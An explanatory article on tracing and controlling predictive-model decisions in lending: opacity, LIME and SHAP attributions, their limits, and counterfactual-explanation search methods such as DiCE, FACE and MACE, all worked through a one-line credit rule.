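# Tracing and controlling model predictions: whether users can change inputs to get a desired output, and what causal models add

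## What it means to trace a prediction and to control it

A predictive model is a function that turns facts about a case, called features, into a prediction. For a credit applicant, the features might be income, age and existing debt. The model usually outputs a score, and a cut-off then turns the score into a decision. Lenders, employers and public agencies use such models to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a social service. The prediction can differ from the outcome, which is what happens afterwards, such as whether the borrower repays.

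People who are turned down tend to want to know why, and how to improve their chances next time. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a thesis on causality and decision-making, gives the example of Mario, a 38-year-old homeowner whose bank rejects his application for a renovation loan. Explaining the rejection means tracing the prediction back to whatever produced it. Getting approved next time means controlling the prediction, and even a perfect explanation of the rejection may not help him do that.

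### A lender with a one-line rule

Consider about the smallest credit model possible. A lender takes an applicant's income, subtracts expenditure, and approves if the result is at least 1:

score = income − expenditure; approve if score ≥ 1.

Suppose an applicant has income 1 and expenditure 0.5, in arbitrary units. Her score, income minus expenditure, is 0.5, so the lender refuses her. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. Here it is the straight line where income exceeds expenditure by exactly 1, so her score is 0.5 below what she needs to reach it.

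This rule is simple, but it may still be opaque to the applicant, because she receives only a rejection letter. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls this shallow opacity, where the bank could find out the reasons but the applicant can't. Under standard, or black-box, opacity, the bank's analysts don't know what the system does either, and under deep opacity they could not possibly know.

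Opacity is a relation between a system and a person. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik reads these as steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. On this definition, a model can be fully computable and still opaque. The developers of a neural network usually have all its weights (the learned numbers inside it) and can run any input through them, yet Zednik remarks that they are often the first to ask for a better explanation. The weights interact in nonlinear ways, and what the network has learned often doesn't correspond neatly to single weights.

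### Traceability

Traceability is the ability to follow a prediction back to the inputs and steps that produced it. For the refused applicant, the whole trace is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is less than 1.

Lawyers and policy writers use the word more broadly. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and to link the result to the people responsible. This requires logs, approvals and version histories. A bank could have complete records of all three and still not know why one applicant's score was low.

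In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature will change its output. This standard applies to whole models instead of single predictions. The loan rule does very well by this test, since an extra 0.1 of income always adds 0.1 to the score. A large network may do badly, even if someone has traced one of its predictions.

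Tracing a prediction through a large commercial system can fail because parts of the system are unpublished. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the roughly 615,000 lines of recommender code that the social network X has published. They started from the timeline a user sees and traced each decision back through the code. In 13 places, code that actually runs depends on a model, a service, a list of labels or a setting that the release leaves out. They could fully reconstruct some components, such as the formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100. For others, they could see the logic but not necessarily the value X uses. For example, the code scales down posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by a default factor of 0.75, but X can override that value in production. The annotations that X's language model Grok attaches to posts appear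 only as a call to something outside the published code.

The parts that decide which posts X filters out and how it ranks the rest were among the hardest to inspect. When X first released code in 2023, it presented the release as a way for third parties to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The 2025 version seems unlikely to allow this, although counting the dead ends doesn't show how much each one affects a given timeline.

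### Controllability

Controllability is the ability to get a desired prediction by changing inputs in ways open to the user. Much of the research on it uses the term "recourse", which *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) defines as a person's ability to get the result they want from a fixed model. For example, a loan applicant tries to get approved under the lender's existing rule.

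A model can be completely traceable and still give someone no control over its prediction. Suppose a lender approves only people aged 50 or over, and says so. A 30-year-old understands the refusal but can do nothing about it except wait 20 years. Ustun and colleagues attribute such cases to ordinary modelling choices, such as using features people can't change. In one of their examples, all the features are yes-or-no, and the most accurate classifier possible just counts the yeses. If the cut-off is strict enough, the lender approves only people with a yes on every feature. Anyone with a no on a feature they can't change will then be refused for as long as the lender keeps the model. Linear models like this one are among the easiest to read, so the lack of control doesn't come from difficulty in understanding the model.

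Users can also control a prediction without being able to trace it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, discuss explanations such as a bank telling an applicant that $5,000 more in income would have got her the credit. This gives her something to aim for, however complicated the model is, and the bank can keep the model secret. Firms therefore have an obvious reason to prefer such explanations to full disclosure. Barocas and colleagues are wary of them because the firm chooses which changes to mention and the applicant depends on its good will.

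They also warn that a firm that gives out many such statements will eventually reveal its model. For the loan rule, two statements are enough. The lender might tell an applicant that an income of 1.5 would have been just enough, and that an expenditure of 0 would have been just enough too. If she knows that the lender uses only those two features and a straight boundary, she can draw the whole line from those two points.

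Weld reproduces a well-known demonstration in which adding an imperceptibly small pattern to a photograph makes the image recogniser GoogLeNet change its label from panda to gibbon. Whoever adds the pattern controls the label, even though a person would see no reason for it to change.

### The model and the world

"Income changes" can mean that a person's true income changes or that the number entered into the algorithm changes. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives each its own variable. The two are normally equal, but anyone with access to the model can enter a different number. Inside this system the inputs cause the output, so a user can work out the result exactly, and get the same result every time, without knowing how income and expenditure are related in real life. If the user enters 1.5 for income and leaves expenditure at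 0.5, the score is 1, which is a yes. Leaving income at 1 and entering 0 for expenditure also gives a yes.

In control theory, Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* calls a system perfectly controllable from a given state if, for every possible final state, some setting of the controls leads there with probability 1. For two variables, *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) defines perfect control as Y being a deterministic function of X, with every value of Y reachable by manipulating X. With expenditure held at 0.5 in the lender's model, income has perfect control over the decision, because an income of 1.5 or more gives a yes and anything less gives a no. For imperfect control, *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) considers how much uncertainty about Y remains after someone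 has set X.

The applicant has to take some action to change her income, and that action may change several features at once. Suppose she takes a better-paid job in a more expensive city. Her income rises to 1.5, which was enough for approval when only her income changed in the model. But her expenditure also rises, to 0.7, so her score is 0.8 and she is refused again.

The side effects of changing an input can also help an applicant. Barocas and colleagues consider a lender that looks at income and length of employment. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more starts again at zero on length of employment, and may fall short despite following the explanation. An applicant who waits for a raise in the same job gains on both features, so a smaller raise may be enough. In tutorial slides from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, Kate earns €50,000, has €6,000 in savings, and is told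 that €5,000 more in income would have got her the loan. That explanation holds her savings at €6,000, though she would have saved more on a higher income.

These explanations are all correct about the model, but each describes a combination of inputs different from the one the person's action would produce. Predicting that combination requires a causal model, which describes how each feature responds when others change.

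*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) separates the features that a model uses to predict an outcome from the features worth changing to affect that outcome, and uses five small artificial systems to show how the two can differ. A feature that the outcome causes can be an excellent predictor, but changing it does not affect the outcome. In lending, a debt collector's letter is associated with default, but destroying the letter does not repay the loan. Conversely, when one feature affects the outcome only through another, the earlier feature ranks low as a predictor even if changing it has a large effect. For example, a record of a training course that raises income adds little to a model that already uses income, but taking the course may be the best thing an applicant can do. According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), existing recourse methods typically optimise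 only for changing the prediction, not the outcome.

### Three kinds of question

The refused applicant might ask any of the following, and they sound more alike than they are.

| Kind | In plain words | For the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What goes with approval? | Do people who earn 1.5 usually get the loan? |
| Doing | What happens if I act? | If I take a job that pays 1.5, will the lender approve me? |
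| Imagining | What would have happened to me had I acted? | Had I taken that job last year, would the lender have approved me? |

The labels come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) presents in nearly this form. It is a hierarchy because answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, as *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states. A lender's archive of past applications, however large, only provides information at the level of seeing. Perhaps nearly everyone in it with an income of 1.5 got the loan, but many of them were older homeowners who spent little. An applicant who raises her income to 1.5 does not also get their housing costs.

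Doing and imagining are harder to tell apart, but a numerical example helps. MPI-SWS uses an invented medical case in which a robot gives a treatment to half of all patients, chosen at random. One patient in a hundred has a particular condition. Patients with the condition go blind only if they are treated, while everyone else goes blind only if they are not.

If we know nothing more about a patient, the chance of blindness is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.5. If a doctor breaks the robot and treats everybody, the chance falls to 0.01. A patient who was treated and went blind must have the rare condition, so she would have kept her sight without the treatment. Treating everybody is clearly the better policy, but treatment was wrong for her. The two conclusions differ because her own history is evidence about something hidden in her case, and the average over all patients leaves that evidence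 out. A loan applicant's record can also be evidence about something hidden, such as her spending habits.

Even so, what would have happened last year is only a guide to what will happen next year. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, objects that existing approaches treat the result of recourse as a counterfactual about a fixed individual, when in practice the lender makes a new decision about the same person later. By then, things the lender never recorded, such as her health or her employer's fortunes, may have changed.

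A "counterfactual explanation" describes a nearby input for which the model would have given a different, specified prediction, such as one with $5,000 more income. MPI-SWS points out that, despite the name, this answers a question about an intervention. We set the model's inputs to chosen values and read off the result, without inferring anything hidden about the person's case.

### Who is asking

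Zednik, using a scheme by Tomsett and colleagues, lists the people involved with a loan-risk system: the tellers who enter the data, the back-office staff who make the decisions, the developers, the examiners who audit the system, the earlier applicants whose records trained it, and the current applicant. They don't all need the same answer or have the same access.

The applicant normally cannot query the model, and she needs to know what her own actions in the world would change. An auditor has to consider many people at once, and check whether the rule breaks discrimination law and whether it leaves some applicants with no way to get approved. Ustun and colleagues built their tools for the second check. The tools run a sample of people through the model and search for changes each person could make. An auditor without access to the model is in much the same position as Bekavac and Mayer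 at one of their dead ends.

Developers can examine the model's internals, and according to Zednik they have to, because improving the model means finding and altering the variables between input and output. Unlike applicants, they can also move the cut-off. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would give the refused applicant her loan without any change in her income or expenditure.

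## Tracing a prediction back to its inputs

One subtraction is enough to fully trace the loan rule's prediction back to its inputs. A credit model with dozens of features may have no formula short enough to read, so people usually settle for feature attribution, which divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods, and *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes such tools as routinely used to justify credit decisions.

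### Fitting a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs only outputs from a model. LIME relies on the idea that even a very complicated model may behave almost like a straight line near a particular input.

LIME first breaks the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes many copies of the input, each with some parts left out at random, and runs the model on each one. Copies closer to the original get more weight, given by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then fits a linear model to the weighted predictions, using only a handful of the parts, and its coefficients are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, this took under three seconds on a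 laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for Google's image network Inception.

The linear model fitted to small changes in the applicant's income and expenditure would be the lender's rule, with a weight of 1 on income and −1 on expenditure.

LIME can reveal when a model's correct predictions depend on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it correctly classified 94% of messages outside its training data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those happened to be in the atheism group.

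If the model's output curves sharply even close to the input, no straight line will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it to the user. The explanation also depends on how the input is divided into parts. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, so removing patches can't show why it chose that label. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, object to pixel-based explanations for a similar reason, and look for causes among features that people can interpret.

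### Averaging over orders

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players. SHAP starts with no features, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction when it arrives. It then averages over every possible order of arrival. The result for feature i is its Shapley value:

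φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is how much adding feature i to S changes the prediction. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

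A model needs a number in every field, so each absent feature needs a substitute value. The simplest choice is a fixed baseline, such as (0, 0), an applicant with no income and no expenditure, whose score is 0. The refused applicant has income 1 and expenditure 0.5.

| Order | Income adds | Expenditure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Expenditure first | 0.5 − (−0.5) = +1 | −0.5 − 0 = −0.5 |
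| Average | +1 | −0.5 |

The two contributions add up to 0.5, which is her score minus the baseline's score. The order makes no difference because the rule adds its parts. For any linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee calculate each feature's contribution directly, by multiplying its weight by the difference between its value and its average.

Order does matter if we explain the decision instead of the score, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. If we add income first, her income of 1 changes the decision to yes (+1), and her expenditure then changes it back to no (−1). If we add expenditure first, the decision stays no, so both features contribute 0. Averaged over the two orders, the contributions are +0.5 for income and −0.5 for expenditure.

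Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The starting value plus the contributions equals the prediction, absent features get zero attribution, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's original settings don't guarantee all three properties, but Lundberg and Lee give a different weighting of the altered copies that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values.

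Every extra feature doubles the number of sets, so the amount of computation grows quickly. Ten features have 1,024 sets, and 43 have about 8.8 trillion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every model. Software often samples some of the sets and estimates the rest.

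### What the contributions leave out

Income's +1 is the effect of moving from the baseline's income of 0 to the applicant's income of 1, not the effect of a raise. She already has that income, so the change is no use to her. The calculation of her score's attributions also doesn't use the lender's cut-off. If the lender lowered the cut-off to 0.5, she would get the loan, but the attributions would still be +1 and −0.5.

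The signs can also mislead her into focusing on expenditure, because it is the only feature that counts against her. Earning 0.5 more works exactly as well as spending 0.5 less, and it is probably easier than cutting her spending to zero.

Changing the baseline can reverse the signs of the contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several common baselines, including all zeros and the population average. Suppose the average applicant earns 2 and spends 0.8, for a score of 1.2. Against that baseline, the refused applicant's income contributes −1 and her expenditure +0.3, so both signs have flipped even though her inputs and the rule are the same. Both attributions are correct, but the first explains why her score is above 0 and the second explains why it is below average.

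*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) draws the same distinction between explaining a prediction against a background and explaining a move from one input to another. The applicant may also be unable to change some of the features with large contributions. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* gives the example of past late payments, which can be crucial to a refusal but which no future effort can undo.

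### Filling in the absent features

SHAP usually averages over many people instead of using one fixed baseline, and researchers disagree about which people to include. Suppose we keep the applicant's income of 1 and treat her expenditure as absent. We can either condition, which means averaging over the expenditures of people who also earn 1, or intervene, which means averaging over everyone's expenditures, whatever they earn. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree in general only when the features are independent, which income and expenditure rarely are.

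Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by conditioning on feature values. To make it easier to compute, they assume that the features are independent, which amounts to intervening on them. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should be defined by intervening instead of conditioning.

Their argument relies on a model with two features, each either 0 or 1. In the data, the two features are always equal, and they are 1 half the time. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the difference to divide between the features is 0.5. Under conditioning, knowing the second feature reveals the first, so each gets 0.25. Under intervening, the first feature gets the whole 0.5 and the second gets nothing.

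Janzing and colleagues also compared the two approaches on smartphone sensor data, using linear models with known weights, and report that intervening was the better choice. This experiment adds little to the argument because they took the correct attribution to be a feature's weight times its distance from its average, which is exactly what intervening gives for a linear model.

Conditioning does have the advantage of using only combinations of features that actually occur. Intervening combines one person's income with another person's expenditure, so the model may have to score someone who earns nothing and spends heavily, a combination that may be absent from its training data. Conditioning could also suit an auditor who wants to know whether a feature the model doesn't use is still associated with low scores. But for an applicant who wants to control the prediction, Janzing and colleagues'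 argument for intervening is stronger, because changing a feature the model doesn't use won't affect it.

### When a fitted model can be read causally

The interventions in SHAP change a model's inputs. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, ask when the same kind of calculation also shows what would happen in the world.

Zhao and Hastie start with the partial dependence plot, a common way to visualise a fitted model. Suppose a model predicts repayment and we want the curve for income. We set every applicant's income to 1.5, keep their other features the same, and average the predictions. Then we repeat this for other incomes. Zhao and Hastie point out that this average has the same formula as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard method for estimating the effect of an action from records. Under the right conditions, the curve therefore shows how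 income affects actual repayment.

The conditions are fairly demanding. The model has to predict well, and the analyst needs suitable plots. The hard part is knowing the subject well enough to draw a causal diagram and check two things in it. None of the other features may be an effect of the one being changed, and they must block every path through which a common cause could link that feature to the outcome.

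Zhao and Hastie plotted house prices against air pollution for 506 areas around Boston. Prices barely changed until pollution reached a certain level, and then they dropped. It seems reasonable to assume that pollution does not cause the other features in the data, such as the number of rooms. It is harder to know whether those features include all the common causes of pollution and prices, and Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal.

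Distance from the city's employment centres is an example of what can go wrong. In the raw data, houses farther out cost more. When Zhao and Hastie varied distance in the model and held everything else fixed, the trend reversed, and the model predicted higher prices for houses very close to the centres. One possible reason is crime. If living closer in means more crime, and crime lowers prices, then holding crime fixed removes that part of the effect of distance, and the plot shows only the direct effect.

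The same problem arises with the applicant's better-paid job in a more expensive city, because a curve that holds her expenditure fixed makes the move look better than it is. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show this kind of direct effect, and uses a causal model to plot the total effect instead. Zhao and Hastie say their plots can suggest causal hypotheses, but warn that they should not replace a randomised experiment or carefully designed observational study.

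### Different models with the same attributions

Suppose the applicant only wants to know about the lender's model, and doesn't care for now how her income and expenditure are related. Attributions can still fail her. Imagine a second lender that ignores any income above 1:

score = min(income, 1) − expenditure; approve if score ≥ 1.

The applicant scores 0.5 here too. Against the baseline (0, 0), her attributions are again +1 for income and −0.5 for expenditure. At the original lender, raising her income to 1.5 gets her the loan, but at this one no increase in income will.

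In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that this is a general problem for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input. LIME is not complete in general, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

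The class of possible models also has to be moderately rich, which roughly means that a model can change its behavior near one input and offset that change elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but purely linear models don't, because dividing a feature's contribution by its distance from the baseline recovers the weight.

Suppose someone uses the attributions to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a raise would increase the applicant's score. Two rates measure how good the answers are: how often the person says yes when the right answer is yes, and how often they say no when it is no, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the two rates can add up to no more than 1. Someone who ignores the attributions and says yes at random 70% of the time already reaches that total, with rates of 0.7 and 0.3, so by this measure the attributions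 are no better than random guessing.

The two lenders have identical attributions, so anyone relying on the attributions must say yes equally often for both. If they say yes more often, they will be right more often about the original lender but wrong more often about the other.

The theorem applies to describing how a model behaves near an input, checking whether it relies on spurious features, and finding recourse. It is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often attributions mislead people about the models lenders use.

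Bilodeau and colleagues also propose a solution, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model directly. A single query with the applicant's income set to 1.5 is enough to tell the two lenders apart. The number of queries needed grows with the number of features and possible changes. A bank that runs its own model can make as many queries as it is willing to pay for, but an applicant usually can't make any.

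### Do the top features change the decision?

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often attributions mislead loan applicants. They trained models on three public datasets and listed the four features with the highest attribution scores for each refused applicant, as a lender might in a refusal letter. Then they checked whether changing any one of those features alone could get the applicant approved, within limits such as not getting younger.

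With logistic regression on a dataset of 5,842 people and 43 features, 77.3% of SHAP's lists and 92.7% of LIME's contained no feature that would get the refused person approved if it alone were changed. These figures somewhat understate how well the methods work, because only 41.0% of the refused people could get approved by changing a single feature. The rest needed to change several at once or could not get approved at all, so no list could have passed the test for them. Among the people a list could have helped, SHAP's lists included at least one feature that worked in just over half of cases, and LIME's in fewer than one in five.

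The results varied a lot between datasets. On a small German credit dataset, none of SHAP's lists contained a feature that worked, although 74.2% of the refused people could have been approved through a single change. On the largest dataset, of about 120,000 people, just over half of SHAP's lists contained a feature that worked.

Leaving out features that nobody can change only raised SHAP's share of useful lists from 22.7% to 29.7% on the first dataset. Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by the chance that changing one of them gets the person approved. They also found cases where a list included the right feature but would have led the person to change it in the wrong direction. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approved by changing that income only if they reduced it by at least 581.

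*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects constructed examples, including one with just two features, in which SHAP's scores are misleading about which features matter. These examples prove that the failure is possible but don't show how common it is.

*GradCFA* (2026) gives more favourable evidence. Its method searches for inputs that flip a prediction and scores each feature by its part in that search. SHAP picked the same top feature as this method on all three datasets. Weight was the top feature in the obesity data, and when the experimenters froze it, the search mostly failed, with a success score of only 0.18. In the fetal health data, freezing either of the top two features made the search fail.

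The two sets of results are compatible because changing a feature can be necessary to flip a prediction without being sufficient. Freezing a feature tests whether the change is necessary, while Cheon and colleagues tested whether it is sufficient. The feature may also be something the person can't change, such as a previous default, which was one of the two highest-scoring features in GradCFA's credit data.

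## Searching for the smallest change that flips a prediction

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would alter the model's prediction, such as one that would get an applicant her loan. A list of important features may not include such a change. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by entering the suggested values. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people these explanations after automated decisions and showed how to compute them.

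Most inputs that flip a prediction make poor advice. The lender would certainly approve the applicant if her income were 100, but knowing that doesn't help her. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the input closest to the person's current one that flips the prediction, which requires a definition of "closest".

### The 2017 formulation

Training a neural network normally means adjusting its weights while the data stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, using the same kind of software. They look for the input x′ that solves

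min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual input and x′ is the candidate that the search adjusts. The model predicts f(x′) for the candidate, and the person wants the prediction y′. The squared term measures how far the prediction is from that target, and d(x, x′) measures how far the candidate is from the actual input. The number λ sets how much missing the target matters compared with moving away from x. Maximising over λ penalises any miss so heavily that the solution is the nearest input that hits the target.

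The search starts with a low λ and a random candidate. It changes the candidate a little at a time, in whichever direction lowers the total, until no small change helps. If the prediction is still too far from the target, the search raises λ and continues. It can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the total worse but a better answer exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

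For the refused applicant, x is (1, 0.5), f is income minus expenditure, and the target is 1. If d is the sum of the squared changes, these are the best candidates as λ rises:

| λ | Income | Expenditure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.167 | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 1.238 | 0.262 | 0.976 |
| 100 | 1.249 | 0.251 | 0.998 |

The candidates approach (1.25, 0.25), the nearest approved point by straight-line distance. They never quite reach it, so someone has to decide how close is close enough. The lender would still refuse a score of 0.998, so it is safer to aim slightly above the cut-off.

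### How the distance chooses the advice

Under Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the point (1.25, 0.25) is √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35 from the applicant, while raising income alone to 1.5 moves the applicant 0.5. This distance squares each change, so one large change adds more distance than two small ones with the same total. The advice is therefore to earn a little more and spend a little less.

Now suppose we measure distance by adding up the absolute changes without squaring them. Earning 0.5 more has a distance of 0.5, and so does spending 0.5 less, or any split between the two that totals 0.5. Infinitely many answers therefore tie for nearest, and which one the applicant is given depends on where the search started.

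Wachter and colleagues suggest a weighted version of this second distance as a default:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features k. MAD is a feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a person's value and the median. Suppose it is 0.5 for income and 0.2 for expenditure. Earning 0.5 more is then a distance of 0.5/0.5 = 1, while spending 0.5 less is a distance of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Any combination of the two falls in between, so the single nearest change is to earn more. If other people's expenditures varied more than their incomes, the advice would be to spend less, although neither the applicant nor the lender's rule had changed.

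This distance tends to produce answers that change only a few features, which makes them easier to explain. Wachter and colleagues compared it with two others on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their previous grade-point average and their score on the law school entrance exam. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For one student, the answers were:

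| Distance | Grade-point average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Grade-point averages normally stop at around 4, so the first answer is impossible. Exam scores vary over a much wider range than grades, so if a one-point change in either counts as the same size, the search tends to change the grades.

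The dataset coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search at first suggested values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When Wachter and colleagues allowed only 0 and 1, its suggestions for both black students in their examples included changing their race to white. This shows that the model's predictions for those students depended on race. But the researchers warn that a suggestion that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it is only one way to change the prediction.

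Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, measured how the choice of distance affects the advice. For each of 500 people whom a model predicted to have low incomes, they found the smallest change that flipped the prediction. The answer changed the person's age in 13% of cases when distance meant the number of features changed, 20% when it meant the total change, and 84% when it meant the largest change to any one feature. About a third of all the answers required the person to get younger.

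### Offering several answers

When many answers are equally near, one option is to show the person more than one. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for a whole set of answers at once. It minimises

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K)

The first two terms are much like Wachter's, except that DiCE stops penalising a candidate once its prediction is safely past the cut-off. The third term rewards answers that differ from each other. K is a matrix whose entry for answers i and j is 1/(1 + distance between them). Its determinant, det(K), is close to zero when two answers are nearly the same.

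With two answers, the determinant is 1 − s², where s is the entry that compares them. If both answers are (1.25, 0.25), their distance is 0, so s = 1 and the determinant is 0. If one answer is to earn 0.5 more and the other is to spend 0.5 less, the absolute differences between them add up to 1, so s = 0.5 and the determinant is 0.75. Among the equally near answers, these two are as far apart as possible, so DiCE favors this pair.

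Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets, with 500 people from each. Nearly all its answers flipped the prediction and differed from each other, even when they asked for ten at a time. They also repeated a single-answer search from random starting points, much as Wachter and colleagues suggest. On a dataset about reoffending, most of the ten answers from this simpler method were duplicates or failed to flip the prediction. But DiCE's answers were farther from the person's actual input, because varied answers can't all be as close as possible.

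Varied answers can still be impractical. In one example, the model predicts that a single 22-year-old woman with a high school education earns under $50,000. One of DiCE's four suggestions for her is to be a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Users can tell DiCE to keep sex and age fixed, but it can still combine the remaining features in impossible ways. In the same dataset, nearly 80% of the answers changed the person's education, and over a third of those were infeasible. Most of the infeasible ones gave the person a higher degree without making them older.

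### Staying close to real cases

A search that only minimises distance can return a combination of features that no real person has. One example is the suggestion that the applicant keep her income of 1 and spend nothing. Wachter and colleagues point out that the same kind of search, run on photographs, produces images that would not occur as real photographs, such as the panda that a network labels a gibbon.

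*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons not to suggest a profile that nobody resembles. The profile may be unachievable, and models tend to be less reliable where they had little data, so a lender might approve someone with that profile who then defaults. Even a realistic profile may be hard to reach. In the paper's example, a bank tells low-skilled mortgage applicants to double their salary, which may be hard without first improving their skills.

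FACE suggests only points that exist in the data, and looks for a chain of real cases leading to them. It first links every pair of records that are close to each other, except where the link would require an impossible change, such as a change of sex. It then sets the length of each link to the distance between the two records multiplied by a penalty that is larger where data are sparse. Finally, it finds the shortest route from the person's record to any record that lies in a dense enough region and for which the model gives the desired prediction with enough confidence.

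Suppose the lender's archive contains applicants at (1.2, 0.5), (1.4, 0.55) and (1.7, 0.6), whose scores are 0.7, 0.85 and 1.1. FACE could give the refused applicant a path through the first two to the third. This path is longer than raising her income to 1.5 and keeping her expenditure at 0.5, but expenditure rises with income along it, as it does in the archive.

But the archive records different people, so the chain doesn't show that anyone has moved along it. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) describes FACE as based on the hypothesis that an answer is actionable if such a path exists. Poyiadzi and colleagues ran their experiments on an artificial dataset and a set of handwritten digits, so they didn't test the hypothesis on people. With the digits, FACE turned a 0 into an 8 through a series of other 0s.

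FACE can also require a lot of memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that one widely available version needs memory that grows with the square of the number of records. A dataset of 150,000 people requires a table with 22.5 billion entries, so in practice people run FACE on a sample.

### Exact search

The searches by Wachter and colleagues and by Mothilal and colleagues use gradient descent, so they can miss the smallest change that flips the prediction. They also need a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, which rules out decision trees. Karimi and colleagues avoid both problems with MACE, which turns the search into a series of yes-or-no questions for a logic solver.

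MACE first rewrites the model as a logical formula, which for the loan rule is "income − expenditure ≥ 1". It then uses a solver to check whether any approved input exists within a given distance of the applicant, and halves the range of possible distances after each check. Using the sum of absolute changes as the distance, an approved input exists within 0.5 of the applicant, but not within 0.25 or 0.375. The search closes in on 0.5, and ten checks are enough to find the smallest distance to within 0.001. Each negative result proves that no approved input exists within the distance checked.

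Further conditions are easy to add, such as a fixed age or a requirement that each new answer differ from the earlier ones. In one example, a model predicts that a borrower, John, will default. His latest bill is $370 and his latest payment was $40. MACE's first suggestion is to pay $1,448 while spending about the same. The second is to reduce the bill to zero and pay $1,241. The third is to reduce the bill to zero, pay $390 and earn a graduate degree.

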